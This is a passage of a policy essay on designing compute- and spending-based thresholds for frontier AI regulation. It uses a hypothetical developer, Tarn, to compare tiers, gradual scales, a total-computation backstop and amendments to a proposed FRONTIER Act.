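C is the training computation in units of 10^26. Cutting C from 1.05 to 1.00 now saves $10 million × 0.05 ÷ 1.5, or about $0.33 million. The developer would lose $1 million in earnings by making the cut, so it has no reason to do so. Tarn Large would pay the full $10 million under either rule.

Tiers give some of the same benefit. If the $10 million were divided into steps of $1 million, $4 million and $5 million, a developer could save at most $5 million by staying just below a threshold. Bunching among American banks fell when regulators made a similar change. Each tier of the FRONTIER Act adds duties to those of the tier below, though a developer's obligations still jump at each threshold.

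Gradual duties also suit internal use, where engineers may start relying on a model they were testing without any clear decision to do so. If the required testing and auditing increased with the computation used to run Tarn Large, Tarn would have light duties during a trial in January and heavier ones by March, and nobody would need to identify the day research ended.

A developer could game a gradual scale by splitting the activity, because each part gets its own free allowance. In the formula above, one model at 2 × 10^26 operations costs $10 million, while two models at 10^26 operations cost $3.33 million each, or $6.67 million in total. Two smaller models are rarely as good as one large one, so few developers would split a training run to save money. Splitting internal use between subsidiaries would be easier, so the scale for internal use should apply to the whole corporate group.

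Some duties cannot be gradual, since a developer either reports an escaped model or does not. A scale also takes more work to administer. The study of Chinese manufacturers found that a notch can work better than a scale where relabelling is easy.

### A backstop that ignores labels

The leverage ratio is a backstop to risk-weighted capital rules for banks, because a bank can't improve the ratio by moving a loan into a safer class. An AI law could similarly count all the computation a company uses for general-purpose AI in any 12 months, including training, experiments and running finished models. A company that used more than 10^26 operations would have to secure its weights, contain its models, report serious incidents and keep records that an inspector could examine.

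Tarn would cross this line around the end of October 2028, halfway through training Tarn Large. Suppose that in 2029 it uses 3 × 10^26 operations for experiments and another 10^26 to run Tarn Large for its staff and partners. Labeling any of this computation as research, evaluation or product work would not change the total of 4 × 10^26. The backstop also reduces the benefit of shifting computation from training to inference, because it counts both.

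The backstop's weakness is that it treats harmless and dangerous work alike. A company that runs a popular translation service might have to comply, while a small team with a dangerous model might not. The backstop also gives companies it already covers no further reason to choose safer projects. These are good reasons to keep its list of duties short and leave detailed testing to other rules.

Companies could avoid the rules by moving computation elsewhere, much as American banks avoided the leverage ratio by selling expected loss notes to get conduits off their balance sheets. Tarn could pay an independent institute to run the experiments on the institute's machines. This would be hard to hide completely, because the experiments need many chips, which somebody has to buy or rent. A regulator could compare developers' reports with the records of cloud providers, which have less reason to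 misstate them.

### Costs to research and open release

Few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations today, so most academic work falls outside all these designs. This could change as computing gets cheaper, which is the best argument for the Under Secretary's power to raise thresholds. Fine-tuning is a more immediate problem. Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run towards the total of anyone who modifies the model, so a university group that fine-tuned an open frontier model for an afternoon might have to file a release report when it published the result. Setting a minimum for the modifier's own compute, as the EU's one-third rule does, would prevent this.

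Small laboratories do best under designs with a high spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high threshold also saves a regulator's scarce technical staff for the companies that matter most. A registration scheme would be a small burden on a small laboratory if it involved only a short form, but strict caps could rule out useful research, such as a study with several hundred volunteers, so the regulator would need to be able to approve exceptions.

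Conditional exemptions are especially hard for open-weight developers to keep, because nobody can cap the number of people who use published weights. A research group would lose its exemption as soon as it released its model. Lawmakers could avoid most of this harm by applying the conditions only to models above the frontier threshold, whose publication deserves an assessment anyway.

In the United States, the First Amendment also limits government control of research and publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government may still regulate what code does, under a less demanding test. It is less clear how this applies to model weights, which people cannot read as they read source code. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court found that California had probably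 violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could similarly challenge a requirement to publish a risk report, although test results are more factual than a company's view of what counts as hateful.

These limits make rules about conduct easier to defend. Duties to secure weights or contain agents, and thresholds based on spending or computing operations, don't depend on what a researcher wants to study or say. An exemption that let an official decide which questions were truly scientific would be easier to challenge, and a rule requiring permission to publish would be easier still. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come closest to requiring permission, since they could stop a release. The bill lets developers challenge the emergency power on constitutional grounds without waiting for a final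 order.

### Designs that combine well

Tarn avoids a release report on either model because the American texts require one only when a model is above the compute threshold and the developer releases it. Tarn Large meets only the first condition, assuming the evaluation claim succeeds, and Tarn Small meets only the second. Each added condition gives a developer another way to avoid the rule. The FRONTIER Act's tiers have the same weakness, because a company can avoid a tier by staying below either the revenue or the spending line.

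Joining conditions with "or" closes these loopholes but covers more companies, including harmless ones. A sensible compromise is to attach a few light duties to a broad trigger, for which the total-computation backstop is a good choice, and heavy duties to narrower triggers. Spending tiers can determine which companies need audits and outside assessments, and duties for internal use can rise with the amount of use. A conditional exemption can free small, contained projects from all but the backstop duties.

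Under this combination, the law would apply to Tarn from October 2028. Tarn could use the exemption to let 30 researchers study Tarn Large in January, but would lose it when the other engineers joined them. By July, Tarn would already be assessing the model's risks, so calling the partner scheme "evaluation" would do little more than let it publish the results later. It would have to assess Tarn Small before releasing the weights because it had trained that model on Tarn Large's outputs.

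The FRONTIER Act could get fairly close to this with four amendments:

- Define affiliates to include direct control, and count anyone who acts in concert with the developer, as the bill's emergency orders already do.
- Drop the revenue condition for companies with very high AI spending.
- Let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold for developers already in the large tier.
- Require a release report for any model that a frontier developer trains largely on its own frontier model's outputs.

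The main burden would fall on heavily funded laboratories with little revenue, which would have to adopt a framework, undergo an audit and report regularly on internal use for the first time. A company that had never trained a frontier model, or worked closely with one that had, would have no new obligations.
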